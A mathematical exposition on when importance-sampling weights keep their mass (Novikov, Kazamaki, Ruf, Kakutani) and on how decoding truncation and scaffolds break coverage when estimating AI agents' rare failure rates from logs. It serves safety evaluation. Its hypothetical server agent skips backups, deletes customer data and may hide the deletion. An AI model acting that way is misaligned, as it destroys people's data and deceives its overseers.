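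The weight does not always lose mass when the process leaves the region. Mijatović and Urusov consider a process with dY = |Y|^α dt + dW under q and the discrepancy θ = Y. For α > 1, Y reaches infinity in finite time under both laws, but the weight loses mass only when α ≤ 3. They comment that for α > 3, Y escapes "so quickly" that the weight keeps its mass. Ruf's test makes this precise, because Y grows like (t* − t)^{−1/(α−1)} near the explosion time t*, and the integral of its square is finite only if α > 3. One of Wong and Heyde's corollaries appears to equate losing mass with leaving the region, but Mijatović and Urusov point out that it needs further assumptions.

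Ruf's test concerns an event under p, but Novikov's expectation is over paths from q. How can an average over sampled paths rule out something that no sampled path does? The link is a change of law. Under p, the process Wᵖ = W − ∫θds is Brownian motion. As long as the accumulated discrepancy is finite, weighting by 1/L turns an expectation under q into one under p:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\frac12A}\big]=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\exp\Big(-\int\theta\,dW^p\Big)\Big].$$

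If A becomes infinite on some paths under p, the integral behaves on those paths like a Brownian motion run for unlimited time, so the exponential passes every level i. If we stop when it reaches i, its expectation at that moment is at least i times the probability of these paths. The expectation would grow without limit as i increases if that probability were positive, but Novikov's condition puts a finite bound on it, so the probability must be zero. Ruf (2011) proves Novikov's theorem this way in *A new proof for the conditions of Novikov and Kazamaki*.

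An evaluator could not confirm the condition by averaging exp(½A) over sampled paths, because an average of finitely many finite numbers is always finite. This holds even for the Bessel process, where the true expectation is infinite. Verifying the condition requires knowing how θ behaves, including in regions the sampled paths have not visited.

### Criteria for several dimensions

Ruf's test is exact but can be hard to apply, because it requires determining whether an integral explodes instead of evaluating an expectation. In one dimension, a classical test by Feller determines this from explicit integrals of the drift and noise. For processes with several components, Bayraktar and Xing give conditions directly on the drift and noise. They apply these conditions mainly to models of asset prices, where a discounted price that loses expected value corresponds to a bubble.

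Suppose that the process obeys dY = μdt + σdW under q, so that its drift under p is μ + σθ. Let a = σσᵀ be the matrix of noise strengths and ν the outward direction at a boundary point. On a smooth boundary, what matters is the sign of the *Fichera drift*,

$$\widetilde F=\big\langle\mu+\sigma\theta-\tfrac12\operatorname{div}a,\;\nu\big\rangle,$$

which is the outward drift under p after a correction for how the noise changes near the boundary. If it is positive anywhere on the boundary, some paths escape there under p and the weight loses mass. If it is zero or negative everywhere, the weight is a martingale, provided that the process does not run off to infinity under p and that a further local condition holds at points where the Fichera drift is zero and θ is unbounded. The theorem also assumes that the coefficients behave smoothly enough up to the boundary.

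The Bessel example fits once we square the process, because squaring makes the drift continuous at zero. Under q, Y = X² obeys dY = 3dt + 2√Y dW, with a = 4Y. The outward direction at zero is −1, so the Fichera drift is −(3 − 2) = −1 and the boundary repels paths. Under p, the term σθ = 2√Y × (−1/√Y) = −2 reduces the drift of Y from 3 to 1, so the Fichera drift becomes −(1 − 2) = +1 and paths exit at zero.

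Bayraktar and Xing also show that if θ stays bounded near a boundary, the process can reach that boundary under p only if it can under q. The search for lost mass in continuous time can therefore focus on infinity and on places where θ is unbounded. Corners and edges of the region need separate treatment.

Shortening the runs does not restore the guarantee. If the coefficients are reasonably regular and do not depend on time, then either the weight is a martingale for all time from every starting point, or it has already lost mass by any time T > 0 from every starting point. The loss can be tiny, though, as it is for the Bessel process at T = 0.04.

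### When the condition fails and no mass is lost

Novikov's abstract describes the 1972 condition as close to a necessary one. That is true of the constant, since no constant below ½ is enough, but many weights that lose no mass still fail the condition. In a simple example from Krylov, θ is ½ until the path W leaves the interval from −π to π, and zero afterwards. (Krylov's text has ¼, but the calculation requires ½.) The weight never exceeds e^{π/2}, or about 4.8, and a bounded weight cannot lose mass. But long exit times are likely enough to make E_q[exp(½A)] infinite, so the condition fails.

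For a drift that grows with the path, take θ = W, with W started at zero. For T below π/2,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac12\int_0^TW_s^2\,ds\Big)\Big]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\cos T}}.$$

This is 1.36 at T = 1 and 3.76 at T = 1.5. It is infinite for T ≥ π/2 ≈ 1.57, so Novikov's condition then fails on the interval taken as a whole.

But the weight is a martingale for every T. Under p the path obeys dW = W dt + dWᵖ, so it tends to move away from zero, but only exponentially fast. Its mean square at time t is (e²ᵗ − 1)/2, so the average of ½∫W²ds under p is (e²ᵀ − 1)/8 − T/4, which is finite for every T (about 6.2 at T = 2). Because its average is finite, the integral is finite with probability one under p, and the weight passes Ruf's test.

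Klebaner and Liptser use the same idea to give a new proof of a criterion due to Beneš. Under this criterion, the expected weight is one for every T if θ² ≤ C(1 + W²) for some constant C, which means that the discrepancy grows at most linearly with the path. The criterion also covers discrepancies that depend on the largest value of |W| so far. If the discrepancy grows faster, the weight can lose mass. Ruf notes that this happens with θ = W², where the drift under p is the square of the position and the path reaches infinity in finite time. The direction of the drift also matters. For Brownian motion reflected at zero with θ = λXᵞ and γ > 0, Bayraktar and Xing find that the weight is a martingale exactly when γ ≤ 1 or λ ≤ 0.

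Novikov's condition can also handle θ = W if we apply it separately to pieces of the interval shorter than π/2, say 1.5. If the path is at w when a piece of length h begins, the expectation for that piece is exp(½w² tan h)/√cos h, which is finite for every w. So the expected factor by which the weight changes over the piece is one, whatever came before. Seven such pieces cover the interval up to T = 10. The expectation over the whole interval is infinite because it is taken over the product of all the pieces' exponentials, but the martingale property requires only that the expected factor for each piece be one given the past.

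### Kazamaki's condition

Novikov's condition depends on θ only through θ², so it holds for θ exactly when it holds for −θ. But the expected weight can be one for θ and less than one for −θ, as in an example from *From CKLS Process to CIR-type Process* (2025). Let θ = 1 until W first reaches the level 1, at time S, and zero afterwards. The final weight is exp(1 − S/2), and its expected value is one because the mean of exp(−S/2) is e⁻¹. With θ = −1 until S, the final weight is exp(−1 − S/2), and its expected value is e⁻², or about 0.135. This is the probability that the path ever reaches the level under p, where it drifts away from it. A_T equals S in both cases, so a valid criterion that uses only A cannot hold for either weight, even though the first loses no mass.

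Ruf states Kazamaki's condition from 1977, which uses M itself and can tell the two apart:

$$\sup_\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\frac12M_\sigma}\big]<\infty,$$

where σ ranges over all bounded stopping times strictly before T, meaning rules for stopping that use only the past. With θ = 1 in the example, M never exceeds 1 and the condition holds. With θ = −1, M has no upper limit and the condition fails.

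Novikov's condition implies Kazamaki's, because exp(½M) is √L times exp(¼A), and by Hölder's inequality its mean is at most the square root of E_q[exp(½A)]. For θ = W, Kazamaki's condition holds up to T = 2, while Novikov's holds only up to T = π/2. Beyond T = 2 both conditions fail, although the weight is still a martingale.

UCLA's notes use Kazamaki's name for a different weakening, which requires Novikov's expectation to be finite only at every time before T. This condition is not sufficient. If we speed up the clock so that the example with θ = −1 fits into one unit of time, A is bounded at each time before 1, but the expected weight at time 1 is 0.135.

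### Versions for jumps

An agent's driver moves only by jumps, and for such drivers several quantities could replace ½A. *On discontinuous martingales* (Novikov, 1975) gives conditions for some of them. *An extended Novikov-type criterion for local martingales with jumps* (Sokol, 2012) shows that if all jumps are upwards, half the sum of the squared jumps can replace ½A, and that the constant ½ is again the best possible. This result doesn't help with agents, because with coverage the increments ΔMₜ have mean zero at every step, so they cannot all be upwards unless they are all zero, which means that p and q agree.

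Two conditions by Lépingle and Mémin from 1978 do allow downward jumps. Larsson and Ruf (2014), in *Convergence of local supermartingales and Novikov-Kazamaki type conditions for processes with jumps*, prove them by translating an expectation under q into one under p, as in the continuous case. For a driver that jumps at fixed steps, with coverage and ratios rₜ = 1 + ΔMₜ, either of the following is sufficient for the weight to keep its mass, even over an unlimited number of steps:

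$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\exp\sum_t\Big(\log r_t+\frac1{r_t}-1\Big)\Big]<\infty\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\exp\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\Big]<\infty.$$

Here KLₜ is the KL divergence of p from q at step t, given the history. The first condition requires that no ratio be zero, while the second also allows actions that p never takes. Both sums reduce to ½A in the limit of small Gaussian steps.

The two sums differ greatly for large jumps. At the server agent's backup step, the first sum increases by 94.4 if the agent skips the backup (r = 0.01) and by 0.06 if it makes one (r ≈ 1.42). The second sum increases by 0.34 in both cases, because KLₜ depends on the probabilities of the possible actions and not on which one the agent takes.

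## What makes weights integrate to one in step-by-step runs

Lépingle and Mémin's two conditions ensure that the weights integrate to one in runs of unlimited length. Evaluators usually cap the number of steps, and then coverage alone is enough to ensure this, however large or variable the ratios are.

### The loss formula

Suppose that no run has more than K steps, with padding for shorter ones, and that the environment ratios again cancel. Let G be the set of runs that q could have produced at every step, from the prompt to the last action. Then

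$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_K\,\mathbf{1}_F]=p(F\cap G).$$

The earlier two-line proof also applies to step-by-step runs, because a run's probability under q is a product with one factor per step. The product is positive only if every factor is positive, so q generates exactly the runs in G.

The running weight also shows when the mass disappears. Let uₜ be the probability, given the history, that p takes an action at step t that q never takes. The conditional mean of ΔMₜ is −uₜ, so at step t the expected weight falls by

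$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_{t-1}]-\mathbb{E}_q[L_t]=\mathbb{E}_q[L_{t-1}u_t]=p(\text{the first uncovered action comes at step } t).$$

No later step makes up for the fall, because the expected weight never rises. The lost mass is the sum of these probabilities over all steps, plus the probability of any prompts that never occur under q. In continuous time, Bayraktar and Xing's formula has the same form, except that a path can leave q's region without any single step that is impossible under q.

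*RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models with data from an outside policy, proves a version of the formula for rewards. The bias of the weighted average equals minus the target's expected reward from runs outside G. When rewards can be positive or negative, errors from different gaps can cancel. But a failure indicator is never negative, so a gap in coverage can only make an agent look safer than it is.

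Li, Bi and Ding (2026) point out in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* that, without extra assumptions, no number of logs from the same policy can determine what an uncovered action contributes.

### Losing route B

Suppose the reckless version of the server agent takes route A in 20% of runs and never takes route B. Each route A failure then has a weight of 4×10⁻⁵/0.2 = 2×10⁻⁴, and the expected estimate is again 4×10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴. After 400 runs the relative standard error is 10%, the same as in the earlier example with both routes open, so the spread of the results would not alert the evaluator.

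The mean weight depends on the step at which q gives zero probability to an action that leads to failure. If the reckless version still starts rebuilds but always makes a backup, the probability lost at the backup step is 0.02 × 0.003 = 6×10⁻⁵, so the mean weight is 0.99994. If it never starts a rebuild, the same failures are missing, but the loss comes one step earlier and also includes every rebuild that would have ended well. The total loss is then 0.02, and the mean weight is 0.98.

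An evaluator who averages the weights could notice the second gap but would have great difficulty noticing the first. Even if all runs without a deletion had equal weights, the standard deviation of a single weight would be about 0.5. A mean of 0.98 would then be two standard errors below one after about 2,500 runs. A mean of 0.99994 would need about 280 million runs to reach the same threshold, while direct counting needs only a million to measure the failure rate to within 10%.

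### Why coverage is enough

With coverage at every step, uₜ is always zero and the expected weight stays at one. This is a case of a general theorem by Jacod and Shiryaev (1998), which Ruf (2016) quotes and extends in *Piecewise constant local martingales with bounded numbers of jumps*. Over a fixed number of steps, a local martingale is a true martingale if the negative part of its final value has a finite expectation. Weights are never negative, so they always meet this condition. *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026) states the theorem for local martingales whose final value is at least zero.

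Prokaj and Ruf (2017), in *Local martingales in discrete time*, give a short proof of the main step, which they trace to a 1972 theorem of Meyer. Let τₙ be times such that freezing the local martingale at τₙ makes it a martingale. At step t, the history already shows whether the process has frozen. If it has not, its next value is the same with and without freezing, so the mean of the next value, given the history, equals the present value. For any given history, the process has not yet frozen when n is large enough, so this equality holds at every step. If the process is nonnegative, we can then average the equality over histories, one step at a time, back to the start.

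This argument depends on there being a next step, which continuous time doesn't have. Between any two moments, a continuous weight can rise above each level n with a probability of order 1/n, which is how the Bessel weight loses its mass.

The theorem also requires the process to be nonnegative, or at least not too negative. In Prokaj and Ruf's counterexample, the process starts at zero, a number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a fair coin toss then moves the process to 1/U or −1/U. Given U, the expected change is zero. But the mean of 1/U is infinite, so the final value has no expectation and the process is not a martingale.

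A moment condition like Novikov's is therefore unnecessary under a step cap, and it can fail even when no mass is lost. Take two Gaussian steps of unit variance, where p and q agree on the first step and differ on the second by a drift θ = W₁², the square of the first step's result. Given W₁, the second factor exp(θΔW − ½θ²) has mean one for any θ, so the expected weight is one. But the discrete counterpart of Novikov's expectation is the mean of exp(½W₁⁴), which is infinite. In continuous time, the drift θ = W² does lose mass, because the drift can respond to the path's growth infinitely many times in a finite time.

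For language models, coverage is often easy to arrange. A standard model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, so two models with the same vocabulary cover each other unless a decoding setting removes some tokens. The amplified models of Reichherzer and colleagues keep this property. They multiply each token's probability under the base model by a power of the ratio between the base and fine-tuned probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to one, which keeps positive probabilities positive however strong the amplification.

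### A moment check that passes with mass missing

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose that at some step q always takes action 1, while p takes action 2 with probability 0.01. The only ratio that can appear in a log is 0.99, so the weight is 0.99 on every run and its variance is zero.

A Novikov-style check for this step uses ½(ΔM)² in place of ½θ²h. Since ΔM is always −0.01, the expectation is exp(0.00005), or 1.00005, which is finite and barely above its minimum of 1. If the same step occurs 100 times, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, on every run. Almost two thirds of the mass is lost, but the variance is still zero and the check gives 1.005.

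Lépingle and Mémin's condition on log r + 1/r − 1 also holds, because this sum grows by only 0.00005 per step. Whether their condition on KL divergences holds depends on how one computes the divergence. Over p's full list of actions, the divergence is infinite because action 2 has positive probability under p and zero probability under q, so the condition correctly fails. With coverage, the same divergence equals the average of r log r − r + 1 over the actions that q takes, and an evaluator might use this formula because it needs only logged ratios. Here, without coverage, the formula gives 0.00005, so the condition appears to hold.

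None of this contradicts the theorems, which all assume that the driver M is a local martingale. A driver that falls by 0.01 at every step is not one. The weight splits into two parts:

$$L_t=L_0\,\prod_{s\le t}(1-u_s)\;\times\;\prod_{s\le t}\frac{r_s}{1-u_s}.$$

The ratios in the second product have mean one at each step. They compare q with a modified target, which follows p but chooses only among the actions q can take, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. A moment condition could at best show that the second product keeps its mass. All the loss is in the first product, and computing it requires the probabilities p gives to actions that never appear in the log.

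### Runs with no fixed end

An agent usually decides for itself when it has finished, so without a cap the length T of a run is a stopping time that may be arbitrarily large. If q covers p at every step and F depends only on what happens before the run ends, *Wald's likelihood ratio identity* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[L_T\,\mathbf{1}_F\,\mathbf{1}_{T<\infty}\big]=p(F\text{ occurs and }T<\infty).$$

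The proof sorts runs by length. Whether a run ends in failure at exactly step n depends only on its first n steps, so the formula for a fixed number of steps gives the probability of that event under p. Summing over all n gives the identity. Boutsikas, Rakitzis and Antzoulakos (2010) prove a version for independent steps this way in *On the relation between the distributions of stopping time and stopped sum*, and *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* uses the same sum for runs of bounded length.

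If F includes every run, the right-hand side is the probability that a run from the target p ends. The weights of finished runs therefore integrate to one only if a run from p is certain to end. *E-values and sequential power-one tests for monotonicity and unimodality* (2026) accordingly requires a stopping time that is finite with probability one under both laws.

A random walk shows how weights can fail to integrate to one. The walk starts at zero, moves up or down by one at each step, and stops when it first reaches +1. The upward probability is 0.5 under q and 0.4 under p. Both laws allow both moves at every step, so coverage is complete. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Random Walks, Large Deviations, and Martingales* gives the probability that a walk with upward probability a ≤ ½ ever reaches k as (a/(1−a))ᵏ. For k = 1, this is one under q and 2/3 under p.

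Every run from q ends. Each upward move multiplies the run's weight by 0.8, and each downward move multiplies it by 1.2. A walk that stops after k downward moves has made k + 1 upward ones, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.96ᵏ, which is never more than 0.8. The weights have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so 10,000 runs would give an average of about 0.667 with a standard error of 0.002. The missing third is the probability that a walk under p drifts downwards forever.

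Before the walk stops, this third sits in the runs that are still going:

| Steps taken | Share of q's runs still going | Expected weight they carry | Their average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.335 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.333 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00080 | 0.333 | 418 |

At any fixed step, the expected weight over all runs, finished and unfinished, is exactly one. Unfinished runs become rarer as the steps continue, but their weights grow fast enough that they still contribute a third of the total. In the limit no unfinished runs remain, so that third is lost.

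Failures that happen in finite time are unaffected, because Wald's identity applies at the step where each one occurs. Suppose a run fails if the walk reaches +1 within three steps. Under p this has probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.496. Under q, half the runs stop after one step with weight 0.8 and an eighth stop after three steps with weight 0.768, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.768 = 0.496. But if the failure is that the agent never finishes, for example because it retries the same command forever, the failure has probability one third under p and the estimate from finished runs is zero.

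An evaluator who caps the number of steps has to decide how to treat runs that reach the cap. With a cap of 100 steps on the walk, about 8% of q's runs are unfinished. If they keep their running weights and count as a separate outcome, the total is one, and their share, 0.335, is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the target is still going. If the evaluator discards them, the total falls to 0.665. If the evaluator also excludes them from the run count, the average weight becomes 0.665/0.920 = 0.723, which matches neither the probability of stopping within 100 steps nor the probability of ever stopping.

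When estimating a failure rate, scoring capped runs as zero is correct if only failures before the cap matter. Leaving them out of the count inflates the estimate, here by about 9%. Li and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining their target as performance over a stated number of steps.

If runs are certain to stop under both laws, the weights still integrate to one even with no limit on the number of steps. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) studies a system that puts a yes-or-no question to one language model after another until the evidence for one answer passes a threshold. Whichever answer is correct, the evidence tends to move towards the threshold for that answer, so the questioning ends.

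Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, uses such stopped weights to estimate the chance that a walk that tends to drift down leaves an interval at the top. The best sampling law for a distant upper boundary reverses the drift so that the length of the run cancels out of the weight. In the ±1 case, if the target has upward probability 0.4, the best q has upward probability 0.6. Each upward move then multiplies the weight by 2/3 and each downward move multiplies it by 3/2, so every run that leaves at +10 has a weight of (2/3)¹⁰, about 0.017, whatever its length.

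### Uniform integrability and Kakutani's dichotomy

The unfinished walks are an example where *uniform integrability* fails. A sequence of weights is uniformly integrable if the part of the average that comes from weights above y goes to zero as y grows, at the same rate for the whole sequence. A weight that is a martingale at every finite step has a limit, and the limit has mean one exactly when the sequence is uniformly integrable. Novikov's theorem in continuous time works by ensuring this property.

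A martingale weight that starts at one always integrates to one over a fixed number of steps. Ruf shows that the number of steps matters, not the time they take. In his counterexample, a process starts at one and either doubles or drops to zero, with equal probability, at times 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. By time 1 there have been infinitely many coin tosses, and the process is certain to be at zero. This process is the importance weight for a coin p that always lands heads, sampled using a fair coin q. After n tosses the weight is 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ and zero otherwise, so its mean is one, but the only infinite run that p can produce has probability zero under q. A time limit keeps the mean at one for a real agent only because each token takes some minimum time to generate, which limits the number of steps.

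Continuous weights can lose mass at infinity in the same way. For an unlimited horizon, Ruf's test requires the discrepancy accumulated over all time to be finite under p. Reweighting Brownian motion, stopped at zero, into the Bessel process passes the test at every finite time but fails it over an unlimited horizon. The stopped path eventually reaches zero, so the final weight is zero on every run.

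Kakutani showed in 1948 that when steps are independent, the weights of an endless run keep either all their mass or none of it. The outcome depends on the *Hellinger affinity* of the two distributions at each step, which is the sum of √(p·q) over their outcomes. It is one if the distributions are identical and smaller otherwise. *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021) states Kakutani's result for steps where both distributions give positive probability to the same outcomes. If the product of the affinities over all steps is positive, the final weight has mean one. If the product is zero, the laws of the infinite run are mutually singular and all the mass is lost.

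For a fair walk q and a walk p with upward probability 0.4, the affinity per step is √0.20 + √0.30 ≈ 0.9949. The product over steps is 0.006 after a thousand steps and tends to zero, so all the mass is lost if neither walk ever stops. Any constant discrepancy has this effect, as Boutsikas and colleagues explain. By the law of large numbers, the share of upward moves settles at 0.5 under q and at 0.4 under p, so one can tell from an infinite run which law produced it.

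If the discrepancy shrinks over time, whether the weight keeps its mass depends on how fast it shrinks. With an upward probability of 0.5 − 0.1/t at step t, the product of the affinities stays near 0.99 and the weight keeps its mass. With 0.5 − 0.1/√t, the product tends to zero, but so slowly that it is still about 0.93 after a million steps.

For Gaussian steps of unit variance with predetermined shifts s₁, s₂, …, the product is exp(−⅛Σsₜ²). It is positive exactly when Σsₜ² is finite, as is exp(½Σsₜ²), so Novikov's condition is both necessary and sufficient here. A 1965 theorem by Shepp extends the test on Σsₜ² to other noise distributions with sufficiently regular densities.

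An agent's steps depend on what came before, so the affinities must be conditional on the history. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) computes them this way for infinite binary sequences, by summing over the two possible next symbols after each prefix. *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures* (2021) bases its criterion for dependent steps on the sum of the resulting local distances. With coverage, the lost mass is the probability under p that one minus the affinity, summed over every step of a run, is infinite. This makes the criterion a discrete counterpart of Ruf's test.

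The loss of probability mass can now be partial. In the walk that stops at +1, the sum stops growing when the walk ends, so it is finite on the two thirds of p's runs that end and infinite on the third that never end.

### Where Novikov's condition applies

Novikov's condition in its original form applies to systems that move continuously in time under Brownian noise, such as a model of a drone in gusty air or of particles in a solvent. Continuous positions alone do not make it apply. Li and colleagues test their method on a simulated lunar lander and on real driving logs, where positions vary continuously but the agent acts in discrete steps, so the discrete formula applies.

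Computers also simulate continuous systems in small steps, and a simulated weight can have mean one when the continuous weight does not. The Bessel process is again an example. In a simulation with steps of length h, each step under q moves X by h/X plus Gaussian noise with variance h, while each step under p adds only the noise. The weight is a product of factors exp(θΔW − ½θ²h) with θ = −1/X, and each factor has mean one given the history. The mean weight is therefore exactly one for any finite number of steps, but as h shrinks, the weight at time 1 converges to 1/X, whose mean is 0.683.

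The true Bessel process never reaches zero, but its simulated version can occasionally jump across. Stop each run where this happens and freeze its weight, which leaves the mean at one. By the loss formula, the crossing runs carry an expected weight equal to the probability that the walk under p crosses zero. The approximate values up to time 1 are:

| Step length h | Weight carried by runs that stay above zero | Weight carried by crossing runs | Share of q's runs that cross | Average weight of a crossing run |
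|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.3% | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 0.03% | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.003% | 10,000 |

Crossings are rare because the push away from zero grows as the path nears zero. From a distance of a√h, the push takes the average next position to (a + 1/a)√h, which is at least 2√h, so the noise has to exceed two standard deviations toward zero to carry the path across. The path must also first come within a few multiples of √h of zero, and by then its weight is of order 1/√h. A sample of 1,000 runs at the smallest step length would probably contain no crossing, and its weights would average about 0.683 even though their expected value is one.

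A different simulation of the same process has a real gap in coverage. Let X move up or down by 0.1 at each of 100 steps, with equal probability under p. Under q, let it move up with probability (X + 0.1)/(2X), which approximates the Bessel push. At X = 0.1 this probability is one, so q never steps to zero, while p does half the time. The weight is exactly 1/X and its mean is 0.680. The mass that the continuous weight loses can be missing from the discrete weight or present in runs that hardly ever occur, depending on the time discretization.

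In *A Weak Convergence Criterion Constructing Changes of Measure*, Blanchet and Ruf (2012) consider approximate weights that all have mean one and converge in distribution to the continuous weight. They show that the continuous weight has mean one exactly when the approximate weights are uniformly integrable. Uniform integrability fails in the Bessel simulation with jumps across zero, where weights above any fixed threshold κ still contribute about 0.317 to the average as h shrinks.

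Because the criterion works in both directions, if the continuous model satisfies Novikov's condition, refining the time step cannot push a fixed share of the mass into ever rarer runs with ever larger weights. How large κ must be, and therefore how many runs it takes to see most of the mass, depends on the model and cannot be determined from the finiteness of the expectation alone.

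## How decoding and logging leave failures uncovered

With a cap on the number of steps, a reweighted failure estimate is right on average if q can produce every failure that p can. In practice, the evaluator must also compute weights that equal the true ratio p/q and include every sampled run in the average. Common settings in the software that runs and logs agents can break all three conditions.

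Papers on rare failures differ in how much coverage their methods need. Most change the model and keep the prompt fixed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the model unchanged and samples error-prone versions of school maths problems more often.

| Work | What q changes | Where q must be positive |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model | Every output that p can produce |
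| Yang and colleagues | Model | Every failing output that p can produce |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Model | Every failing output that p can produce |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompts | Every prompt that p can draw and on which the model can fail |

Angell and colleagues also express their condition as a finite KL divergence of p from q. A finite divergence implies coverage, because any uncovered run would make it infinite. Coverage implies a finite divergence if outputs have a maximum length and a finite vocabulary, because the divergence is then a sum of finitely many finite terms. Reichherzer and colleagues state these assumptions explicitly.

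If runs have no maximum length, the divergence can be infinite even when q covers p completely. For example, suppose a run lasts n steps with probability 1/(n(n+1)) under p and 2⁻ⁿ under q. Every length is possible under both, so the weights have mean one. But log(p/q) grows roughly in proportion to n, and the average of n under p is infinite, so the divergence is infinite too.

### Truncated decoding

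The software that samples from a language model often discards unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling picks among the k most probable. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives a formula that divides each kept token's probability by the kept total, Z, and assigns every other token zero.

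Suppose an evaluator logs an agent with nucleus sampling but wants its failure rate with full sampling. Each logged token then has a ratio of Z, the total probability that full sampling gives to the tokens in the nucleus. If Z is 0.999 at every step, a run of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. This is also the share of full-sampling runs of that length that stay inside the nucleus, so about 63% include at least one token that nucleus sampling never emits.

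The server agent runs the old script on live data with probability 0.004 and skips the backup with probability 0.003. If each choice is a single token, the safe alternative alone exceeds the 0.95 threshold, so the nucleus contains nothing else. The truncated agent therefore never deletes data, and the estimate is zero instead of 10⁻⁴. In the reckless version, which skips the backup 30% of the time, skipping and making the backup would both stay in the nucleus. Truncation is therefore most harmful when the logs come from a well-behaved agent.

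Greedy decoding produces one run per prompt, so the estimate for that prompt is either zero or the probability of that one run under p. Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of one decision rule to estimate how another would perform, and researchers in that field call this lack of coverage *deficient support*. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats fully deterministic logging as a strict special case.

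Truncating only the target p leaves no failures uncovered, because the proposal q can take actions that p never takes. But the evaluator needs to compute p with the deployed settings, including the temperature. Temperature creates no zeros, but it changes every ratio because it raises each probability to a power before rescaling.

If the software truncated the samples, dividing the models' untruncated probabilities gives incorrect importance ratios. Suppose that, at one step, the tokens left after truncating q have a total probability of 0.95 under the untruncated q and 0.99 under a full-sampling p. The computed ratios then average 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04, while the correct ratios average 0.99. Over a hundred such steps, the computed weight would average about 62.

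DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by training on its own sampled answers. Importance ratios correct for changes to the model since it produced those answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that truncated sampling gives the old and new versions different sets of possible tokens, which "violates the principles of importance sampling" and destabilises training. DeepSeek therefore saves the set of tokens kept at each step and applies the same set to the new version.

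This works for training, but an evaluator who copied it would estimate the failure rate of a different agent. The estimate would omit failures outside the saved sets and multiply the weight of each failure inside them by 1/Z at every step. With Z = 0.999, those factors multiply to about 2.7 over 1,000 tokens, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

Even very mild truncation can matter for rare failures. In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drop only tokens less than about 2.3×10⁻⁶ times as probable as the most probable token, accepting a small, bounded bias in return for stable training. But an estimate made with this pruning would miss a failure that depends on one token with probability 10⁻⁶.

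The simplest fix is to log with the full vocabulary. Angell and colleagues sample the start of each answer from a steered model, whose internal activations they shift towards harmful behaviour, and the rest from the target model. They write that this switch ensures a finite KL divergence, but it guarantees coverage only for the tokens sampled from the target model. Coverage of the earlier tokens depends on sampling the steered model without truncation.

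### Scaffolds that fix or block actions

A *scaffold* is the program around the model that reads its output, runs its commands and returns the results. It can change the probability of an action without changing the model. Suppose a scaffold rejects malformed tool calls and makes the model retry until it produces a valid one. The probability of the accepted call is then the model's probability for it divided by the chance that an attempt is valid. If an attempt is valid 90% of the time under p and 50% under q, the ratio of the models' own probabilities is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times too large. Keeping the rejected attempts in the run and including their ratios removes the error.

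Test scaffolds also block dangerous commands. If the test server rejects all requests to delete customer data but the real server carries them out, no logged run contains a deletion, so the estimated probability of deletion is zero. The evaluator can instead count the command itself as the failure. This works because whether the agent issues the command depends only on what happened before the block, and the two servers behave the same until then. The logged runs still don't cover anything the agent would do after a successful deletion, such as hiding it.

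Fixed rules are harmless if they also apply in deployment. For example, if a scaffold always runs the test suite before saving code and customers' agents do too, that step contributes a ratio of one. But if customers' agents may skip the tests, the log has no examples of what happens when they do.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies this problem for systems that make a single decision, such as a recommendation. Its formula for the bias is the one-step version of the loss formula. In the paper's example, rewards lie between −1 and 0. However much data there is, learning from the log may select a policy with an expected reward of −0.7 when one with an expected reward of −0.1 is available.

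"Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support" compares three repairs: forbidding the uncovered actions, considering only policies that rarely take them, and filling in a guessed reward for them. Only the third still estimates what the evaluator set out to measure. For a failure estimate, it means multiplying the probability of reaching each uncovered action under p by a guess at how often that action leads to failure.

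Assuming that every uncovered run fails gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the reckless server agent starts rebuilds but always makes a backup, this assumption adds 0.02 × 0.003 = 6×10⁻⁵ to the estimate, which then happens to equal the true failure rate. If the agent never starts a rebuild, the assumption adds 0.02, which is 200 times the true rate.

Another older approach uses cases near the boundary of a rule. The estimator in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) handles logs from policies that are random in some contexts and deterministic in others, and relies on nearby contexts where the logging policy took a different action. For a scaffold that blocks commands above some risk score, an evaluator could compare runs just above and just below the cut-off, but this would reveal little about commands far above it.

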